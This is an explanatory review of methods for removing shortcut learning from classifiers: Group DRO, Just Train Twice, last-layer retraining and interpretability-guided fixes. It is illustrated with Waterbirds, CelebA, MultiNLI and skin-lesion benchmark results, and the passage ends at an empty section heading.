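# Removing shortcuts from AI models with and without interpretability

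## Shortcuts, how they are measured, and three kinds of fix

A machine-learning model takes a shortcut when it predicts from something that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not what the task is about. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) cites an image classifier that identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Such a model does well when the tag and a horse appear together, and badly when only one of them appears. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation and the Clever Hans effect. The last is named after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was picking up cues from the people who asked them. Some fixes use only examples, labels and the model's answers, while others need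 a person to look at what the model relies on and recognise it as wrong.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the terminology, distinguishes a correlation in the data from a shortcut, which exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. The correlation can mislead a model whether it holds in the world at large (waterbirds spend more time near water) or comes from data collection, as when every waterbird picture happens to carry a photographer's signature.

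### The Waterbirds benchmark

Much of the research on fixes uses Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They built it from two existing photograph collections: CUB, which has pictures of birds with the species and a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird, and Places, which has pictures of scenes. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background and 5% have the other one.

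The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature, the one that defines the task. The background is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Other authors call it a spurious feature or a confounder, although in causal inference a confounder is more narrowly a common cause of two things. Which feature is the shortcut depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses this same example to point out that if a developer wanted to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the shortcut.

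A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the shortcut feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and group labels are annotations that identify each image's group. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the group sizes. The last column gives the score of an imaginary classifier that uses only the background and predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water.

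| Group | Training images | Test images | Background-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

The minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, make up 240 of the 4,795 training images. A model that relies on the background misclassifies them. These images are the only evidence in the training set that the label follows the bird. Without them, bird and background would predict the label equally well, and the images and labels would not show which one the developer meant.

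### Three accuracy figures

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image counts equally in the average, and there are about 62 times as many landbirds on land as waterbirds on land, so the landbirds on land carry about 62 times the weight.

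The background-only classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95.0%), but it gets every image in both minority groups wrong. A model therefore gains little training accuracy by also looking at the birds. Two other measures reveal the errors on the minority groups. Below, A_g is the share of group g that a model classifies correctly, n_g is the number of images in that group and N is the total number of images.

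- Ordinary accuracy is the sum of (n_g / N) × A_g, so large groups dominate. Here it is 95%.
- Average group accuracy is the plain mean of the four A_g. Here it is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin.
- Worst-group accuracy is the smallest A_g. Here it is 0%.

Low worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a classifier relies on the background. A classifier that always answers "landbird" also has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an average group accuracy of 50%, though its ordinary accuracy on the training set is only 76.8%. Distinguishing it from a classifier that relies on the background requires checking which groups are misclassified.

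Real networks fall between these extremes. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in the ordinary way. It reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on the worst group. Because the test set is balanced between backgrounds, they weighted the groups by their training proportions to compute the average. That average is only about two points higher than a classifier would get by ignoring the bird. But the worst-group accuracy is well above zero, so the network was making some use of the bird.

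The worst-group accuracy reported for ordinary training varies a lot between papers, so a new method's gain means little unless it is measured against a baseline from the same experiment. On Waterbirds, Chakraborty and colleagues report 76.8%, and Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 73.2%. Sagawa and colleagues got 6.7% when they stopped ordinary training after a single pass through the data.

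Waterbirds also makes it easier for developers to choose training settings. They do this by comparing scores on a validation set, a portion of the data held back for the purpose, and the Waterbirds validation set is balanced too. It has 133 waterbirds on land. A random sample of the training data of the same size would have about 14, so misclassifying one more bird would lower the group's accuracy by about seven points. Sagawa and colleagues say that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. Delzer and Bender keep the skew in their own comparison because a developer with scarce, biased data would face it.

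### Four jobs

Removing a shortcut from a model involves at least four steps: noticing that the shortcut exists, marking which examples it affects, removing the model's reliance on it, and checking that the reliance is gone. A method can do one of these very well and be no help with the others. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) arrange roughly these steps in a cycle, which they repeat when they find another shortcut.

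People often identify a shortcut before any algorithm runs. Sagawa and colleagues define their groups from prior knowledge of what is likely to mislead a model. Without such knowledge, someone has to search for shortcuts, and not all tools find the same ones. Pahde and colleagues studied networks that estimate children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists place a lead "L" beside the hand to record which side it is, and the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand. A model can estimate age from the size of the letter. The researchers discovered this by visualising what individual parts of the network respond to. A second tool, which automatically groups similar explanations, produced no cluster for this shortcut.

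Marking a shortcut can mean identifying which images contain it or locating it, either as a region of the image or as a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers a network computes between its input and its answer). *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the cycle from *Reveal to Revise* with partly automated annotation for both tasks. Annotation takes considerable work, and it is hard to avoid because four of the five correction methods that Delzer and Bender compare need group labels.

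Researchers can remove a shortcut by changing the training data (adding or reweighting examples), the training objective, or the trained network's internals. Most papers that introduce a new method are about removal.

Two reasonable checks can disagree about whether a correction has removed a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues planted the words "Clever Hans" in some training images of one class of skin lesion. They then applied a correction that adds the model's internal direction for those words to every example during further training, so that the presence of the words no longer carries information. For one network, EfficientNet-B0, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 79.4% on test images that all contained the words. But heatmaps, which score how much each pixel contributed to the output, assigned 63.9% of the relevance to the words before the correction and 65.6% after it. The test set seems the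 better guide here, since it measures the errors that a developer wants to avoid, but it was available only because the researchers knew what they had planted.

### Three kinds of method

Methods for removing shortcuts differ in what they need to see, and in whether anyone has to understand what they see.

Behavioural methods use only inputs, labels and the model's outputs or losses. Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, puts more weight on groups with high loss. *Just Train Twice* (2021) instead gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. These methods don't require anyone to understand how the model works internally, though someone may have to understand the data well enough to define the groups.

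Representation-level methods change or reuse a model's internal activations without requiring anyone to know what those activations represent. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced deep feature reweighting, in which the developer retrains only the last layer of a trained network, using data with equal numbers from each group. This requires access to the activations and, again, group labels.

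An interpretability-guided fix depends on an explanation of what the model relies on and a judgement about whether it should. For example, someone sees from heatmaps that a classifier attends to the trees behind the gulls and decides that trees should not count, and the correction follows from that decision. In counterfactual knowledge distillation, software alters an image until the classifier changes its answer, and a teacher then judges whether the bird has changed or only its surroundings. Delzer and Bender describe the teacher as a human expert in practice, for whom an unbiased "oracle" model can stand in during experiments. The oracle makes large experiments practical, but it is a generous assumption, because a developer who already had an unbiased classifier could deploy it.

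The distinctions between these kinds matter because authors use the word "explainable" for methods of different kinds. ExMap, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, computes a heatmap for every validation image, clusters the heatmaps, and uses the clusters in place of group labels. An existing method such as deep feature reweighting then removes the shortcut. The researchers print some of the heatmaps, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to look at them. The clustering algorithm also doesn't replace a human reader as the oracle does, because it groups heatmaps without judging whether a feature is legitimate. ExMap is therefore a representation-level method.

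Without human group labels, ExMap reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 92.1% for deep feature reweighting with the true validation labels. The closest comparison is with GEORGE, an older method that clusters raw internal features, whereas ExMap clusters heatmaps. With the same last-layer retraining, GEORGE reached 91.7%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, ExMap reached 84.4% and GEORGE 83.3%. Clustering heatmaps therefore worked slightly better than clustering features, which is some reason to compute them, but these results aren't evidence that a person reading the heatmaps would have helped.

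Luo and colleagues cluster the features of a pretrained image network, generate synthetic images to fill out the rare clusters, and retrain the last layer on a balanced synthetic set. This reaches 89.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group without group labels. They acknowledge that some rare clusters may reflect pose or lighting rather than a shortcut. Because no one checks what each cluster represents, the method generates extra images for those clusters too.

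Some methods change category depending on where their labels come from. Delzer and Bender count P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) among the explanation-based methods. It finds the direction in the activations that goes with the shortcut and projects every example's activations so that they no longer differ along it. One way to find the direction is to divide the covariance between the activations and a yes-or-no label for the shortcut by the variance of the label. The arithmetic is the same whether the labels came with the dataset or from a person who found the shortcut by studying heatmaps and marked the images accordingly, but only the second case is an interpretability-guided fix. When the labels came with the dataset, nobody has interpreted the model, and the method belongs with deep feature reweighting.

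So a good score for an "explainable" method is evidence for legible internals, meaning internal features and computations that people can read and judge correctly, only if someone's reading of them contributed to the score. The question is whether a developer who can read a model's internals removes shortcuts better than one who cannot, and the answer may well differ between the four jobs. Waterbirds comes with its shortcut named and every image labelled for it, so comparing methods that use those labels mostly tests removal. It doesn't show how much reading the internals would help a developer who did not yet know that the background was the problem.

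## Training against the worst group: Group DRO and Just Train Twice

A developer who knows that the background is the problem, and who has labelled every training image for it, can change the quantity that training minimises. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues state the objective as

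min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

where θ stands for the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. Apart from the usual gap between training and test data, a low worst-group loss carries over to any test set that mixes the same groups in other proportions, because the average of a mixture cannot exceed its highest component. This covers only groups that somebody defined in advance.

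### The algorithm

The obvious procedure is to find the worst group at each step and put all the weight on it. An earlier algorithm did this, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own version gives every group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of training examples and compute the average loss L_g of each group in it.
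2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the weighted sum of the q_g × L_g.

Suppose η is 0.1, two groups start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 2.0 and 0.1. After ten rounds, the first group's weight is e^1.9, or about 6.7, times the second's. As training lowers the first group's loss, its weight grows more slowly, and another group's weight can overtake it. Tracking each group's loss and weight adds less than 5% to the training time.

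A simpler alternative to Group DRO is to fix the groups' weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues tried this by sampling every group equally often, and on images it came fairly close to Group DRO, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. It failed on MultiNLI, a language dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or neither. The shortcut there is that contradictions often contain words such as "never". Equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below Group DRO (77.7%). Groups differ in difficulty as well as size, and fixed weights don't account for difficulty. They seem to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

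### Why it needs strong regularisation

With default settings, Group DRO helps the worst group much less than its objective suggests. Sagawa and colleagues trained their networks until they classified nearly every training image correctly, including those in the minority groups. At that point every group's training loss is close to zero, so Group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. On CelebA, it scored 41.1% on the worst test group, the same as ordinary training. On Waterbirds, it scored 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, but this was still well below what the same network can reach.

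A large network can reach zero training loss by using the background to classify most images and memorising the exceptions. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a linear classifier that has one shortcut feature, one core feature and 1,200 features of pure noise. After ordinary training, the classifier uses the shortcut to separate the majority examples and the noise to memorise each minority example. New minority examples have different noise, so this memorisation doesn't help classify them.

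The remedy is regularisation, meaning anything that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues used early stopping and a penalty on large parameters, which they raised from the default 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds. Under the strong penalty, neither ordinary training nor Group DRO could fit every training image, so the objective determined which images the network got wrong. Ordinary training did poorly on the minority, with worst-group accuracy of 35.7% in training and 21.3% in testing, while Group DRO reached 97.5% and 84.6%. With early stopping, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% for ordinary training and 86.0% for Group DRO.

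Even then, small groups generalise worse than large ones. Under the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 point for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds about 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training therefore prioritises the small group over the large one until the small group's training loss is about 0.23 lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too strong, and the large groups did worse.

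### Errors in place of group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, a requirement that Just Train Twice is designed to avoid. The developer first trains a network normally for a limited number of passes through the data and lists the training examples it misclassifies. The developer then trains a final network on a dataset that repeats each listed example several times and includes every other example once. The first network is expected to rely on the shortcut because it hasn't had time to memorise much, so its errors should be on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

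*Just Train Twice* checks this idea against the true group labels. On Waterbirds, the error list contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the list. The over-representation reported for each group implies that about 27% of the list were landbirds on water and about 53% were waterbirds on water. So more than half of the errors came from a group whose background gives the right answer. The likely reason is that waterbirds are only 23% of the training set, and a briefly trained network tends to miss the rarer class.

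These extra images helped, since removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group barely changed it (86.0%). The method seems to work by roughly rebalancing the groups, and it matters little which particular images it picks within each group.

Errors are a poor substitute for group labels in several situations. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and the list of errors shrinks almost to zero. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse with fewer or more. Errors are also less informative when the shortcut is weak. On MultiNLI, only 2.2% of the list belonged to the worst group, and Just Train Twice gained less than half as much as Group DRO. If the shortcut holds for every training example,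 a network that relies on it makes no errors that could expose it.

*Just Train Twice* gives these original test scores:

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

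Over these two datasets and two language datasets, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

### What re-tests found

These gains shrank when other researchers repeated the experiments. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and ran each combination five times. They also added simple baselines, including group subsampling, which discards training data at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images.

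Group subsampling scored 89.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 87.1% for Group DRO, a difference well within the noise. On CelebA, group subsampling scored 85.6% and Group DRO 86.9%. The ordinary-training baseline changed even more, to 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, probably because of the wider search over settings. Just Train Twice scored 85.6% and 75.6%, so it no longer had an advantage over ordinary training on either image dataset, though it kept one on comments from online forums (67.8% against 61.3%). Sampling the classes equally often did better than Just Train Twice on average over four datasets (76.2% against 74.1%). Neither of these two methods uses group labels in training, though every method in this comparison used them for tuning. Group DRO clearly won only on MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method passed 70%.

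Subsampling helps, even though it throws away 95% of the data, because it leaves half of the waterbirds on land and half on water, so using the background no longer helps a network predict the label. Reweighting is more fragile. Idrissi and colleagues point out that if an unregularised linear classifier can separate its training data, it ends up at the same boundary whatever positive weights the examples carry, whereas deleting examples can move the boundary. Their deep networks behaved similarly. Without strong regularisation, Group DRO lost 10.3 points and subsampling lost 1.5. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a type of linear classifier and under certain conditions, balancing lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values.

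In the largest re-test, *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. Their main results are for the hardest setting, where there are no group labels for training or tuning, so methods that need groups have to treat each class as one group. Averaged over the 12 datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice and 64.5% for Group DRO. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, did best with 66.2%. The improvements were confined to datasets with spurious correlations or rare classes. There was little gain when an attribute was rare in the training data, and the methods tended to do worse than ordinary training when an attribute was missing from it.

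Newer papers still use inconsistent baselines. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty that discourages the last layer from using directions in the internal activations that separate backgrounds within a class. They report 91.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and compare this with a Group DRO score of 78.6%, taken from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, adjust stored activations so that a last layer trained on them does better on the validation images with the highest loss. They report 93.1% and list Group DRO at 91.4%, the figure from the original experiments. The method of Park and colleagues is therefore either 12.6 points better than Group DRO or 0.2 points worse, depending on which Group DRO score is used. Compared with the original score,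 the HSFM result is a gain of about two points on this benchmark after more than six years of work.

### Choosing the wrong groups

All of these experiments define the groups by the shortcut the benchmark's designers planted. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when developers define the groups by something else. Its motivating example is a real chest X-ray classifier that did better on one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex had not helped. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as signs of disease, were more common in the X-rays of one sex.

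The researchers recreated this pattern in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut is a pacemaker, which agrees with the label in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the other. A developer who compares accuracy by sex sees a gap, and might well run Group DRO with the two sexes as groups. But the sexes are already equally common, so balancing them changes nothing, and the pacemaker still agrees with the label in 87.5% of all images.

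Across the four datasets, grouping examples by both shortcut and label raised the area under the ROC curve on unbiased test data (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) by more than 0.07 in some cases. Other groupings lowered it by up to 0.08 compared with ordinary training. Grouping by the second attribute, such as sex, hurt performance in 10 of 16 experiments. It also wasn't the best way to close the performance gap between that attribute's subgroups, which was the reason for using it. In one comparison, accuracy on the worse-off half of the second attribute was 70.5% with ordinary training, 69.4% when that attribute defined the groups, and 77.9% when the shortcut and the label did.

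Inaccurate labels for the right groups did much less damage. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but even when half were wrong, both methods still beat ordinary training. Identifying the right shortcut seems to matter far more than labeling every example correctly for it.

### The labels in the validation set

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but someone still has to choose how long to train the first network, how many times to repeat the examples it gets wrong and how strongly to regularise. The researchers chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they tuned for average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both are lower than ordinary training scored in the table above, although that baseline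 was also tuned with group labels. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training, conditions in which networks memorise the minority examples.

Idrissi and colleagues found the same for all seven methods they compared. Without group labels for tuning, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10.4 to 24.4 points. The best method with group labels in training was only 4.3 points ahead of the best method without them. A new method that "needs no training group labels" may therefore still rely on the more valuable group labels, those used for tuning. *DDB* (2025), for example, generates synthetic images to balance the training data but tunes its settings for worst-group validation accuracy.

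A small number of labels can be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%, which isn't surprising because a sample that small would include about seven waterbirds on land. The bigger problem is that the developer has to know what to label.

Yang and colleagues are more optimistic about tuning without group labels. They suggest choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, meaning accuracy on the model's worst class, which requires only class labels. On six datasets, models chosen this way had worst-group accuracy 1.8 points lower on average than the best models in hindsight, while models chosen by overall accuracy were 15.0 points lower. Some newer papers use similar rules. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy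 when group labels are missing, and *Rank2Replace* (2026) selects models by scores that count each class equally.

The rule helps most when the worst group makes up a large part of its class. The CelebA validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men, so a model could misclassify every blond man and still get 94% of the blond class right. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) reports this problem on CelebA, where selecting by worst-class accuracy favoured the majority group. It concludes that tuning well requires either group labels or a validation set with balanced groups. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so developers who tune on it without group labels still benefit from someone else's knowledge that the background matters.

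### Known and unknown shortcuts

Despite the disagreement over exact scores, the benchmarks show that a developer can remove most of a model's reliance on a known shortcut without reading its internals. The developer needs some training examples that contradict the shortcut and a way to recognise them. On Waterbirds, discarding images at random was enough.

The benchmarks don't test whether a method can discover a shortcut, because knowledge of the shortcut always enters through the training labels, the validation labels or the balance of the validation set. The error list in Just Train Twice comes closest to a way of finding one, since computing it takes no group labels once someone has fixed the length of the first training run. On Waterbirds the list would hold roughly 250 images, few enough for a person to look through, but most would show waterbirds on water, where the background predicts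 the correct label.

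## Retraining only the last layer, and what it shows about the inside of a model

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training usually teaches a network about both the bird and the background, and that a network relies on the background mostly because its last layer gives the background too much weight. If they are right, a developer can correct only that layer and keep the rest of the network. Group DRO and Just Train Twice instead train the whole network, as though it had never properly learned to recognise the bird.

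### How deep feature reweighting works

A ResNet-50 turns each picture into 2,048 numbers, its final features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Deep feature reweighting replaces those weights:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Take held-out data with group labels and cut every group down to the size of the smallest, as group subsampling does.
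3. Run these examples through the frozen network, record their final features, and rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression (a standard way to fit a linear classifier), with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the resulting weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps because the Waterbirds validation set has only about 500 balanced images to fit 2,048 weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7%. Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning.

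Suppose a toy network has only two final features, a core feature c (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and a shortcut s (+1 for water, −1 for land), and it predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. Its original last layer computes c + 2s. A waterbird on land has c = +1 and s = −1, so it scores −1 and the network misclassifies it. If retraining changes the score to 2c + 0s, the same bird scores +2 and the network classifies it correctly, even though the values of c and s have not changed.

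The training data determine which of these two last layers has the lower loss. The logistic loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1). With c + 2s, m is 3 when bird and background agree and −1 when they disagree, which gives losses of 0.049 and 1.313. If they agree in 95% of images, the average loss is 0.112, slightly better than the 0.127 for 2c + 0s. On balanced data, the average for c + 2s rises to 0.681, while 2c + 0s stays at 0.127. The toy case is simplified, and 3c + 0s would beat both on either dataset. In a real network, the core feature is noisier than c, and the shortcut may vary more strongly in the activations, so the last layer can use it with a smaller weight.

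### Has the network learned the bird?

To test their diagnosis, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
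| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background did very badly on ordinary images, but it recognised birds on grey about as well as the others did. So the background must have been overriding information about the bird that the network already had. The same pattern held when the researchers reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the shortcut. With 100% matching, the worst group scored 36.1% on whole images and 92.7% once the birds were removed. The researchers also found that a network's score for a whole image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as the toy case assumes.

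However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. A last layer fitted to an ImageNet network's features scored 88.7% on the worst Waterbirds group, even though the network had never trained on Waterbirds. When networks started from random weights instead, ordinary training scored 6.9% and deep feature reweighting only 53.9%. Much of the ability to recognise birds therefore seems to have come from ImageNet. CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, provides better evidence for the diagnosis, because deep feature reweighting reached 85.0% there without any pretraining.

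In the Dominoes experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks without any pretraining. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. After training, they froze the features, fitted a logistic regression to them using balanced data, and measured how well it predicted the label. This is called decoding, and it is the same operation as deep feature reweighting. Blacking out the top half would be an imperfect test, because a black square looks more like a 1 than a 0.

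At 95% and 99%, decoding came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the bottom halves alone for all three pairs. At 100%, the original networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. Decoding still worked well for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes, but failed for cars and trucks.

Good decoding doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature, because features learned for one purpose can be useful for another. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top halves only and then decoded the bottom halves. Decoding accuracy was 92.5% for 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Decoding from the 95% and 99% networks beat the control for every pair, but decoding from the 100% networks clearly beat it only for the 7s and 9s, where accuracy was 99%. The diagnosis is therefore well supported when the training data contain at least a few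 counterexamples. With none, a network may never learn a difficult core feature, in which case a new last layer can't use it.

### Scores against Group DRO

Kirichenko and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks. In one of them, CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is to rely on mentions of a group such as women or Muslims.

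| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Deep feature reweighting roughly matches Group DRO except on MultiNLI, and it needs far fewer group labels. It lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on CivilComments. It can also work when the starting network is poor, as when retraining raised one Waterbirds network's worst-group accuracy from 24.1% to 88.0%.

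The new last layer does better when it is fitted to examples that the network hasn't seen, probably because the network memorises its training examples. With balanced training data in place of validation data, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. When the researchers kept the minority groups out of the network's training and used them only to fit the last layer, the scores rose to 89.0% and 66.5%, even though these networks had trained on less varied data.

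Deep feature reweighting can also help explain why other methods work. Group DRO might produce better features, or it might only weight the usual features better. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tests this by fitting new last layers to networks trained in different ways. Across several datasets, the features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from Group DRO, so much of Group DRO's advantage seems to come from how it weights features.

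Some shortcuts are partly built into layers before the last one. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classifies it by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images whose original textures had been replaced. Training the whole network on such images raises it to 81.4%.

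### A challenge from skin-cancer images

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on classifying photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant images do, so the researchers pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They fitted a new last layer to 240 validation images, 60 from each group (benign or malignant, with or without a patch).

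| Group | Ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy rose by 21 points on the worst group but fell by nearly 17 on benign lesions without patches. To find out what the new classifier relied on, Le and colleagues examined heatmaps for whole images and for individual features. Retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches, and some of the retained ones responded only to lesions, as the method's supporters would expect. But retraining also kept features that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and responded to the patch instead when there was one. Le and colleagues conclude that the method improves accuracy without removing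 all reliance on the shortcut. They caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the result may not hold for other datasets.

The accuracy figures are evidence of something similar, without any heatmaps. A patch has no bearing on whether a lesion is malignant, yet after retraining, the classifier did much better on malignant lesions with a pasted patch than on those without one. Perhaps it learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which appear only on benign lesions. Balancing the groups can't prevent this if the group labels don't distinguish the two kinds of patch.

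It is also unclear how much of the improvement has to do with patches. Before retraining, a pasted patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions (65.0% against 64.4%). The training set had about 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, whereas the retraining set had equal numbers. This change in balance alone would make a classifier more likely to answer "malignant", raising accuracy on malignant lesions and lowering it on benign ones.

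Retraining the last layer can still remove a shortcut when some features respond to both the lesion and the patch. Suppose c is the response to the lesion and s is the response to the patch. If a network's features are c + s and s, the last layer can recover c by subtracting the second from the first. But if every feature contains c and s in the same proportion, no choice of weights can separate them. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) measured how far this mixing limits the method, using Dominoes images that each show a digit next to a photograph of an object. They swapped the object for one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed, then did the same with the digit. The object's share of the total change was 69.9% after ordinary training and 81.6% after deep feature reweighting. It was 95.6% for a network trained on data where the digit did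 not predict the label.

Chew and Wang trace most of the mixing to an averaging step. Just before the final features, the network holds a grid of values for each feature, with one value for each region of the image. Individual regions usually respond to either the digit or the object, but the network then averages over the whole grid. They replaced this with a weighted average whose weights depend on the image, and retrained it together with the last layer on balanced data. The object's share rose to 95.2%. Dominoes suits this method because the shortcut and the core feature are always in different places. The method would probably help less with a shortcut such as the colour of the object itself.

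### Retraining with fewer group labels

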